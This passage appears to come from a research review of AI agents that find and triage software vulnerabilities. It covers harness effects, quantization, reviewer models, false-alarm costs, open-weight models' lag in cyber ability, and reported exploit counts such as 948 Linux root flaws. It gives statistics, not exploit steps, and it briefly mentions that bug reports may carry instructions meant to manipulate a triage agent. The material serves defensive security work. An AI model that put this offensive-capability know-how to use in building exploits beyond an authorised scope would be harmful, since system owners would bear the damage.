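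Across all ten tasks, about half of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first file. Of those that failed, about 15% succeeded with their second, and from the third onwards each attempt had roughly a 3% chance. Later attempts may succeed less often partly because the hard tasks are the ones that still need them. Persistence can occasionally work, as when the 4B model solved a task with its 135th file. But on the four harder tasks, unsuccessful runs used 94% of the tokens.

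A harness can prevent some of these failures without a better model. For GraphicsMagick, checking the file's format before submission would have exposed the bad signature. Ordinary code could also detect when an agent's reasoning starts to repeat and restart the agent with an empty context. García-Carrasco and colleagues had to limit how much their agents could write to disk, because the smallest model got stuck in a loop during a preliminary run and filled the disk. Someone who has only run a harness with a frontier model may never have needed that limit.

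### Quantization and time limits

Quantized models did about as well as their 16-bit originals in this study. Across five pairs, the quantized versions solved 90 of 150 runs and the originals 85. The samples are too small to rule out a modest loss, especially on harder tasks, but the results don't suggest that a method will stop working on a quantized copy of the same model.

Speed made more of a difference. A time limit that suits a fast hosted model can make a slower local one look incapable. The 16-bit Qwen3.8 27B produced about 23 tokens per second and hit the two-hour limit in 7 of its 12 harder runs. The 8-bit version produced about 42 tokens per second and solved eight of the 12 instead of four. Two of the four extra successes needed more tokens than the 16-bit version could have produced in two hours. The other two finished well within the limit, so speed can't explain them. CyberGym's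 usual limit is one hour, but García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled it because the shorter limit cut off the slower models most often.

On the easier tasks, the 8-bit Qwen3.8 succeeded 13 times and the 16-bit original 17 times. Part of the gap came from a task in which the agent could run the target program and some inputs made the program hang. The 16-bit version set a time limit on 20 of its commands and carried on when an input hung. The 8-bit version set none, and in two of its three runs the first hang blocked the agent until the harness ended the run. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that quantization may disrupt precautions such as setting time limits before it disrupts reasoning about the flaw. Two runs are weak evidence for that, but the harness can easily prevent the problem by putting a time limit on every command and returning control to the agent when it expires.

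### Harnesses that suit a different model

Ji and colleagues also ran three stronger models in each of three harnesses on the 31 advisories with the longest paths. The ranking of the models changed with the harness.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniSWE | 5 | 5 | 5 |

DeepSeek came last in Claude Code and first in OpenHands, while GLM-5.2 went from joint first to last. With so few matches, chance alone could produce this pattern. A separate part of the benchmark gives stronger evidence that GLM-5.2 had trouble in OpenHands. In that part, the agent was given the point where outside input entered and only had to locate the dangerous operation. GLM-5.2 named the right file for 49% of targets in Claude Code, 40% in MiniSWE and 7% in OpenHands, a gap far too large to be chance. GLM-5.2 in OpenHands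 was also the most expensive of the nine combinations in the main test, and accounted for 18 of the 39 failures in which an agent produced no usable finding.

In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek issued many more failed commands in OpenHands than in the other two harnesses, mostly near the start, yet it got its best score there. This is evidence against a poor fit with the harness's tool format as the explanation, though Ji and colleagues did not isolate that cause. Apparently a model can recover from formatting errors if the harness reports them clearly and leaves time to try again.

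The differences in SWE-Test are larger. The table shows the share of the 60 branches that each model reached with the checker available. Terminus 2 is a harness that isn't tied to any of these models' developers.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
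| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | |

All five models did worse in Terminus 2, and DeepSeek replaced GLM-5.2 as the top scorer. Some Terminus 2 runs produced no valid score, and Kimi's 3.7% appears to be one success in 27 runs, but Qwen3.7-Max's fall from 30% to 0% is hard to attribute to luck.

Shi and colleagues point out that Kimi and Qwen did better in their own developers' harnesses than in Terminus 2. Their results also show that both did about twice as well in Claude Code, a competitor's harness, so the developer's own harness isn't necessarily the safest choice. Claude Code may be better for this kind of work, or other developers may train their models with it in mind because so many customers use it. Not every competitor's harness works as well, since Qwen3.7-Max scored only 1.7% in OpenAI's Codex.

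Kimi and Qwen both did worse in Terminus 2 than in their own harnesses, and the number of tool calls alone does not explain why. Kimi typically made about 240 calls in Terminus 2 and 68 in its own harness, while Qwen made fewer calls in Terminus 2 than in its own.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code succeeded on 23.3% of tasks at its default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it acts. At high effort it succeeded on 38.3%, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.6 at their defaults. Each configuration attempted each task only once, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. If a published method specifies a model and a prompt but not the effort setting, a user could follow it exactly and get much weaker results.

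### Methods tuned to one model or one set of cases

Instructions that suit the author's model may not suit another, as the Qwen students' trouble with GPT-5.4's playbook suggested. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. The coding agent GitHub Copilot became less effective at detecting vulnerabilities when DeepSeek-V3 replaced its usual model.

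A method may be deliberately tuned to a particular kind of bug. Fort wrote nano-analyzer's prompts for memory errors in C and C++, which makes sense for scanning the FreeBSD kernel. The same prompts are unlikely to find a faulty password check in a web application, whichever model runs them.

Accidental tuning is harder to notice. Suppose a developer has a method that solves 10% of cases, tests it on 30 of them, and tries 20 rewordings that make no real difference. Each version should solve about three cases, but some will probably solve more by chance. The chance that at least one version solves six or more is roughly 78%. The developer would keep that version and report that the success rate had at least doubled, but the gain would disappear on new cases. The risk grows with the number of versions tried, and an automated search can try far more than 20. EvoHunt's fresh batches reduce this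 risk.

The choice of programs can mislead in the same way. In SWE-Test, the seven models in Claude Code solved every task from the cryptography library mbedTLS and the audio format Vorbis, and none from the Solidity compiler or the data-processing tool jq. On an SQL parser, 82% of runs never reached the right function, compared with 17% for the programming language PHP. Some of these programs probably contributed only one or two tasks, so the most extreme results exaggerate the differences between programs. But a method refined only on cryptographic code could seem ready to use and then fail on a compiler, even with the same model.

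### The same harness with a stronger model

The reverse experiment keeps the harness and replaces the model with a better one. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an autonomous pipeline that finds vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. In one run, it validated and generated patches for 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model fees. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw, including failed attempts.

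OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. In the same research harness, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits for 166.

The harness worked with the older model, finding 166 exploitable kernel flaws, a large number by any earlier standard. But a team that adopted it because of that result and ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol would find less than a fifth as many. Most of the output depended on using the harness with that particular model.

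How much of that gap comes from general ability is less certain. GPT-6 Cyber is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also specially trained for security work, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as training to find and validate exploitable flaws within an agreed scope. The ratio is smaller between two security models. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified vulnerabilities, Bot Mutiny reports 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a ratio of about 1.5.

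A pipeline can also magnify modest differences between models, because a flaw has to pass every stage. If one model is 1.5 times as likely as another to get a flaw through each of four stages, it will end up with about five times as many results (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). This is only an illustration, but it suggests why a model that does slightly worse on single questions can do much worse in a long workflow.

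Shi and colleagues saw a similar spread when they gave five models 12 hours on each of 11 programs. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven confirmed bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two, and Qwen3.7-Max found none.

### Testing a borrowed method

Tests of a model with and without a borrowed method should use the same time limit, token budget and reasoning effort. The SWE-Test results suggest that a new playbook that does nothing could appear to add 15 percentage points if a team ran GLM-5.1 at high effort with the playbook and at the default effort without it. When the borrowed method is an entire harness, the natural baseline is the coding agent the team already uses.

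The test cases should be new to both the method and the model. Ji and colleagues used only advisories from November 2025 onwards, after the models' training data ended. The cases should also resemble the team's own code and be hard enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones. For two of the ten CyberGym tasks in the local-model study, the benchmark's reference input is an empty file, so nearly anything the agent submits will pass. The configurations solved those two tasks in 68 of 72 runs, so the results are almost useless for choosing a configuration. Adding repaired versions of the vulnerable programs would show whether the method also raises false alarms.

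Judging a model requires repeated runs because the same set-up can behave very differently between runs. The 8-bit Qwen3.5 27B submitted 243 bad files for GraphicsMagick in one run but solved the same task with its eighth file in another.

The number of cases needed is larger than most informal tests allow. If a method raises the success rate from p to q, a test that uses separate cases for the two versions needs roughly

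n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 10% to 20%, that is about 200 cases with the method and another 200 without it.

Running the method and the baseline on the same cases usually makes a smaller test worthwhile, because cases that both solve or both miss can be set aside. If the method solves eight cases that the baseline misses and misses only one that the baseline solves, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Several runs on one flaw still count as one case, because they show how reliably the method handles that flaw but very little about how it would handle others.

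## Can triage methods be reused across models?

Triage steps that run code can usually be reused with a new model almost unchanged, while steps that rely on a model's opinion usually need to be tested again.

| Step | What running code can settle | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | Whether the proof of concept crashes the program or breaks a security rule | Whether the claimed flaw caused the crash |
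| Judge whether it is real | Whether suspicious code behaves as the report claims | Whether the behaviour is intended, and whether a realistic attacker gains anything |
| Remove duplicates | Whether one repair stops both proofs of concept | Whether two reports have the same root cause |
| Rate the severity | What a working exploit achieves | How likely and how damaging a real attack would be |
| Propose a fix | Whether the proof of concept stops working and existing tests still pass | Whether an attacker can still reach the flaw another way |

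### Reproducing a finding

Reproducing a reported flaw is the triage step that depends least on the model, provided that every report has the same format. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for unknown flaws in twelve Windows components without the source code. Each agent had to supply a proof of concept, a script to build it and a script to run it. An automatic system then ran the scripts on four fresh pairs of virtual machines and recorded any crash, without having to read the agent's code. The same procedure worked for seven models in three coding agents.

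The replay shows that Windows crashed, but not why. Kim, Lee and colleagues check the cause with a judge, a language model that compares the agent's explanation with the crash records. In a test, the judge rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with the wrong cause. With only 30 cases, though, its true error rate on such reports could still be around 10%.

A failed reproduction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The software company Elastic pays outsiders to report flaws through a bug bounty programme, and its *Agents vs. agents* describes how it triages the reports with Anthropic's Claude. The system rejects about 70% of reports without running anything. When it tries to reproduce a flaw, it succeeds about half the time. Many of the failures happen because the reporter tested an old version or because the behaviour is normal for the reporter's settings.

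A model can also fail to reproduce a real flaw because it isn't good enough, as the Qwen models in García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests often did. A team that switched to a weaker model for this step might reject more genuine reports without noticing.

### Judging whether a finding is real

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested this step by keeping the triage instructions the same and changing the model. Three models judged whether alerts from conventional code scanners were real, either from a single prompt or as agents in one of three coding harnesses. The first test used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs that contain either a planted flaw or a harmless lookalike. Together, four scanners had flagged 98% of the harmless programs. The table shows the percentage that each model still flagged.

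| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

All three harnesses helped Claude, but none helped DeepSeek. Xiong and Zhang found 145 harmless programs that DeepSeek cleared when given a single prompt but flagged in SWE-agent. In many of those runs, DeepSeek stopped checking the alert and looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much. The totals imply that SWE-agent also corrected roughly 120 of DeepSeek's other verdicts, so the harness changed which mistakes the model made more than how many it made.

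Clearing false alarms is useful only if the real flaws stay flagged. Claude in SWE-agent, the best combination in the table, wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker rewrite a database query but 77% of the weak encryption cases, perhaps because it treated them as poor practice that nobody could exploit.

In OpenHands, the models differed even more on 50 alerts from real Java projects. Two of GPT-5's runs gave no verdict.

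| Model | False alarms recognised | Real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

If a team had used this method with DeepSeek and then switched to GPT-5, its queue would have become much shorter, and the team could easily have mistaken this for an improvement. The sample is small and one person set most of the labels, but the gap between 0 of 19 and 12 of 18 is too large to be luck. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may have quite different error rates. A team would have to measure those rates on both real vulnerabilities and false alarms.

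Part of a harness's benefit comes from letting the model investigate. On 50 newer alerts from C and C++ projects, Claude in SWE-agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 accurate alerts. With a single prompt, it recognised only eight false alarms, even when the prompt included the files the agent had opened in its successful runs. A model that is worse at following leads from file to file will probably benefit less from the same harness.

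A model's size and price are poor guides to how well it will judge. Fort gave more than 25 models another harmless program from the OWASP Benchmark. The program puts a user's text into a list between two fixed words, deletes the first item, and uses the second remaining item in a database query. That item is a fixed word, though at a glance the user's text seems to reach the query. The small GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 got this right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the GPT-4.1 models and the larger GPT-OSS-120B got it wrong.

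Fort seems to overstate the results in calling them close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models did better. Several small models failed too, including GPT-5.4 Nano, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. The test is also a single puzzle from a well-known benchmark. Fort first ran it in May 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 solves it.

In Fort's follow-up test with the repaired FreeBSD function, six models judged the code three times each. GPT-OSS-120B called it safe every time, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a vulnerability in all three runs. All six had found the real flaw in the original code every time, so their detection scores did not show how often each would misjudge the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B also ranked in opposite order in the two tests, so it is risky to choose a reviewer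 based on only one.

### When a second model helps

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real flaws are rare. For example, if 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, a model that detects 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will report 8 real flaws and about 500 false ones. Less than 2% of its reports will be correct.

Now add a second check that keeps 80% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. On average, 6.4 real findings and about 50 false ones remain. The ratio of real to false findings is

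(10 / 9,990) × (0.80 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.10) ≈ 0.13

or about one real finding for every eight false ones. The first fraction is the ratio before any checking. Each of the others divides the share of real flaws that a check passes by the share of safe code that it passes.

The last fraction assumes that the second check passes only 10% of the first model's mistakes. It may be wrong much more often on these than on ordinary safe code, because code that fooled one model often confuses others. If both checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the second might keep 60% of the false findings. About 300 would then remain, and only about 2% of the reports would be correct. The second check would have discarded one or two real flaws with almost no benefit.

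Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a different model as the reviewer. In Fort's test on repaired code, the most common wrong argument was that an attacker could bypass the new check by supplying a negative length. FreeBSD stores that length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. Models from several developers still reported the repaired function as vulnerable, and a majority vote would have been wrong in all three rounds.

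*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The overlap may therefore be greatest among the models a security team would most want to use.

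*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. Replacing one checker's verdicts with another system's raised accuracy by 10 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3 points where they overlapped most. Neither study tested vulnerability reports, but a team can still run candidate reviewers on old findings with known answers to see which ones catch the discovery model's mistakes.

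The team would need to repeat this comparison after changing the discovery model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that produced answers with 15 that checked them, and found that checkers missed more errors when a stronger model had produced the answers. The stronger models made fewer obvious mistakes, and their wrong answers were more coherent. A triage method that works well on a weaker model's reports could let through more false reports from a frontier model, even if the triage model stays the same.

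Some teams ask the model to check its own work. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a production codebase and had each model recheck its findings in a new session, using the same recheck prompt for every model. They use the recheck only as a filter, partly because a model may reject a correct finding, and they require a working proof of concept before reporting anything to a maintainer.

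Cloudflare's triage system is separate from its discovery harness and runs on a different model. Its three stages remove duplicates, judge the remaining findings and prepare fixes. By June 2026, the discovery harness had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the total in the triage system to 13,841. Triage removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for engineers.

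Cloudflare also reports that the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell over time from 40% to 11%, while the share it considers high-integrity rose from 35% to 58%. It credits the improvement to better background information from the recon stage, not to the second model. A lower rejection rate can also mean that the validator has become more lenient. In May, Cloudflare wrote that a reviewer with a different model and prompt caught much of the noise that self-review missed, but neither post separates the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

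### Removing duplicates

Checking every pair of findings in Cloudflare's triage system would take about 96 million comparisons, so ordinary code first makes a short list of possible matches for each finding. It does this by indexing the findings by the files and functions involved, the security boundary crossed and any unusual words. An agent then decides whether one repair would fix several of the listed findings. The index works the same way with any model, but the agent's decisions may change when the model does.

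Crash records alone are a poor way to tell whether two crashes come from the same bug, because one bug can crash a program in different places. Kim, Lee and colleagues gave their judge 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, and it sorted them into the right ten groups. Matching the sequence of function calls before each crash would have produced 20 groups.

Merging reports of two different flaws is worse than leaving a duplicate in the queue, because engineers may fix one flaw and close the report on the other. A team with the source code can guard against this by applying the fix and rerunning both proofs of concept.

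### Rating severity

Many organisations rate the severity of security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines factors such as the access an attacker needs and the damage an attack would do. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 bug bounty reports whose severity ratings the software's makers had approved. The models rated flaws too high far more often than too low, and almost never recognised a low-severity one. Combining ratings from several models won't help much if they all rate flaws too high.

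A report's wording contributes to this. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system repeated the reporter's description without checking it. Elastic added a second agent that must score severity before it receives the first agent's score. A step like this is easy to reuse because it controls what information the second agent receives and when, but it can't stop both agents from accepting the same exaggerated report.

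Kim, Lee and colleagues' judge did much better, matching the vendor's labels in 95% of queries. But those labels only described the type of harm, such as running an attacker's code or crashing the machine, and the judge had crash records to work from. A CVSS rating involves more assumptions about how people use the software, and even the published answers can conflict. In a small case study in *Narratives Mislead*, two published labels disagreed for three of four reports.

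### Checking a proposed fix

Cloudflare's triage system checks a proposed fix by running a test for the flaw, which must fail before the change and pass after it. A person reviews every fix before it goes into the code. Cloudflare had earlier let a model write its own patches, and a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else.

Running code is weaker evidence that a patch works than it is for reproduction. One crash proves that a flaw exists, but the flaw can remain after a patch stops one file from causing a crash. For example, a patch to the picture viewer could check the caption's length when someone opens a file but not when the viewer makes a thumbnail. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass every test of this kind while the underlying defect remains reachable.

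*P2Patch* (2026) had an AI system attack patches that had already passed their checks. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacker got around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Using those attacks to improve the patches raised their score from 0.78 to 0.85 on separate tests of whether they closed the original flaw. The method should work with other models, but a weaker attacker would probably find fewer ways around a bad patch, which would make the patch look safer than it is.

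### What people still decide

Curl's maintainers have had to settle many questions that a model couldn't. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, describes a scan with Mythos Preview in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the model had already checked against the source code. Curl's security team reviewed them for several hours and accepted one, with low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg still found the report useful, as it clearly described about twenty bugs with hardly any false positives.

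In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with a program to reproduce the problem. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four were wrong, and the change suggested in one of them would have created the flaw it described. The false positive rate was therefore 9% if any real bug counts as a success, and 89% if only vulnerabilities do.

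Better reproduction would not have resolved most of those disagreements, because the bugs were real. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the same reports might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. An Anthropic researcher had also used the scanner to find a more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Curl rated it high rather than critical because an attack would need an unlikely combination of conditions.

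Organisations can write some of this knowledge down. For example, Elastic's rules state that some of its products send requests to other servers by design, so a report of this behaviour matters only if someone has bypassed a restriction or lacks the right to use the feature. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report, and adding these rates improved its accuracy more than any other change. Elastic says other companies could reuse the system's structure but would need their own rules.

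A company can keep its rules when it changes models, but it should test them again on the new model. Elastic noticed that adding new rules reduced its model's attention to the old ones, and with another model this might happen with fewer or more rules.

On 764 past reports, Elastic's system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time, but rejecting every report would probably have matched most of the human decisions too. In an earlier test on 300 reports, people had accepted only 68% of the reports that the system accepted. Elastic leaves the final decision on every report to a person. It also prevents the triage agent from sending messages or opening tickets, because a stranger's report could contain instructions meant to manipulate the model.

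People also disagree about severity, and Stenberg notes that human reporters, too, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can comment on the rating, and the maintainers will reconsider it if someone makes a convincing case.

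## What do cheaper and open-weight models change about cost and access?

The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, and many cost far less to run. The lag roughly indicates how soon a security method that needs a frontier model could also work on one that anyone can download. Switching to a cheaper model can save little overall, because model fees are often a small part of the cost of finding and confirming a vulnerability.

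### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

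The upper end of AISI's range comes from GLM-5.2's results on the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro was further behind, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But a few months can make a large difference when frontier models are improving quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, two months older, scored 57%.

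In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model, scored where the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI calculated the scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building.

The two estimates overlap, so they may not disagree. They also come from different tests of different models. Exploit building tends to take many steps, and AISI too found a longer lag on its long task than on its short ones. Timing may also have contributed to any difference. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, and AISI had warned in July that its figures didn't show whether open-weight models would match that jump.

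AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models had similar results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months, depending on which date counts. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same.

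A third estimate, from Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks to measure how long a task each model could handle, in human working time. The Decoder reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, and that the task length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. Raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the task length GPT-5.3-Codex could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If cheap models benefit in the same way, their users could make up part of the gap by paying for longer runs.

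All these estimates use release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this favors Chinese labs, because American companies often take months to release a finished model. This matters less to a security team than to someone judging which lab is ahead, because the team can only use the models available to it. A team that never got access to Mythos Preview may have had to wait for another model of similar ability anyway.

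Cyber ability may also be spreading more slowly than general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on general benchmarks, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### What a run costs

AISI found the open-weight models much cheaper than the closed models they matched. The table compares advertised prices.

| Closed and open-weight model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per task that both always solved |
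|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper per run but only about 45 times cheaper per solved task, which suggests that it used more tokens to reach the same answers. GLM-5.2's cost advantage was larger per solved task than per run. But Provos found that the older GLM 5.1 used so many more tokens that an investigation cost about as much as one with Claude Sonnet.

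Neither column gives the cost of finding a vulnerability. The run price covers a fixed number of tokens, and V4-Pro's $1.19 run didn't get as far through the network attack as the $85 run with Opus 4.5. The cost per task excludes every task that either model sometimes failed, which are the tasks where a cheap model is most likely to need repeated attempts.

MindFort, which sells automated security testing, gives figures that include less successful runs. In its *NexBench*, models attack a live target and a validator accepts or rejects their findings. The costs below are model fees.

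| Model | Runs | Accepted findings | High or critical | Total cost | Cost per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 | 22 | 11 | $19 | $0.85 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 | 44 | 26 | $39 | $0.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 25 | 15 | $30 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 68 | 38 | $380 | $5.59 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2 | 16 | 2 | $92 | $5.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 87 | 40 | $1,093 | $12.56 |

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, cost slightly more per finding than Opus 4.8 because it used more tokens than any other model in the test. It also found only two serious flaws, at $46 each, compared with $10 each for Opus. Grok 4.6, a closed model, was almost as cheap per finding as GLM-5.3 Flash and found twice as many flaws in half as many runs.

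With one to five runs per model, the exact ranking means little. The totals may also count the same flaw more than once if several runs found it, which would favour models with more runs. But the differences in cost per finding are too large for either problem to explain, since GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 15 times as much as GLM-5.3 Flash.

### What a confirmed finding costs

MindFort's figures cover the model's work and leave out the time people spend on reports that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a team makes n runs. Each costs c in model fees and produces, on average, s confirmed findings and f false reports. If reviewing a false report costs r, the team pays nc for the model and nfr for the reviews, and gets ns confirmed findings. Dividing the total cost by the number of findings gives

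cost per confirmed finding = c/s + r × f/s

The first term is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. The second is the cost of reviewing a report multiplied by the number of false reports per real one. Reviewing the real report also costs something, but about the same for every model.

The table shows the formula's results for two invented models, assuming that dismissing a false report takes about an hour, or $100, of an engineer's time.

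| | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees per run | $1 | $40 |
| Confirmed findings per run | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| False reports per run | 1 | 0.4 |
| Model fees per confirmed finding | $20 | $100 |
| False reports per confirmed finding | 20 | 1 |
| Cost of reviewing false reports | $2,000 | $100 |
| **Total per confirmed finding** | **$2,020** | **$200** |

The cheap model costs ten times as much overall, even though its fees are one-fifth as high. It would cost less overall only if a review cost less than about $4. Removing its fees entirely would reduce the total only from $2,020 to $2,000.

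A good execution check could reverse the result. Suppose an automatic test costs 50 cents per report, keeps every real flaw and removes 95% of the false reports. The total is then about $130 for the cheap model and $105 for the frontier model. If the test removes 99% of the false reports, the cheap model's total falls to about $50 and the frontier model's to about $102. A team that wants to save money with a cheap model may therefore benefit from improving its checks first.

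Even bug reports that include a crash can take a lot of reviewing. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that in the research behind CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, manual triage of 759 crashes confirmed nine zero-days.

The success rate in the formula, s, can also change. Once a cheap model has found the easy bugs in a program, further runs mostly find them again, so s falls and each new finding costs more. If a model can't find a particular flaw at all, more runs won't help. Published totals also include different costs. OpenAI's figure of about $1,280 per Linux flaw includes failed attempts but covers only model fees.

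### One browser flaw, from $43 to $4

The cost of finding the same flaw can fall quickly. Xint, which sells AI-based security testing, tested whether seven generally available models could find a critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July and cost $4.24 in September, when the cheapest successful run took 13 minutes. An earlier attempt with the best model then available took 25 hours and cost $350 but did not find the flaw.

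Lower token prices can't fully explain the drop in cost, because the earlier attempt cost far more and still failed. Newer models must also be better at the search, or at least at finding this flaw. But one flaw is too little evidence to estimate how fast costs are falling in general, and Xint has a commercial interest in showing that attacks are getting cheaper.

These prices, like those in the Mythos replications, cover only successful searches for a known flaw. If each run cost $4.24 and only one in five succeeded, each success would cost about $21 in model fees.

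### Access without an account

Many teams may care more about access than price. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't need the developer's approval to use it. Access to closed models, including cheap ones, can be restricted at any time. In June, OpenAI limited the initial preview of its GPT-5.6 series to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The limit applied to the low-cost Luna as well as the flagship Sol (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026).

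Xint announced in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted it into their selective cyber programmes. An established security company can make a good case for access, but a student or a volunteer who maintains a small library may find it harder.

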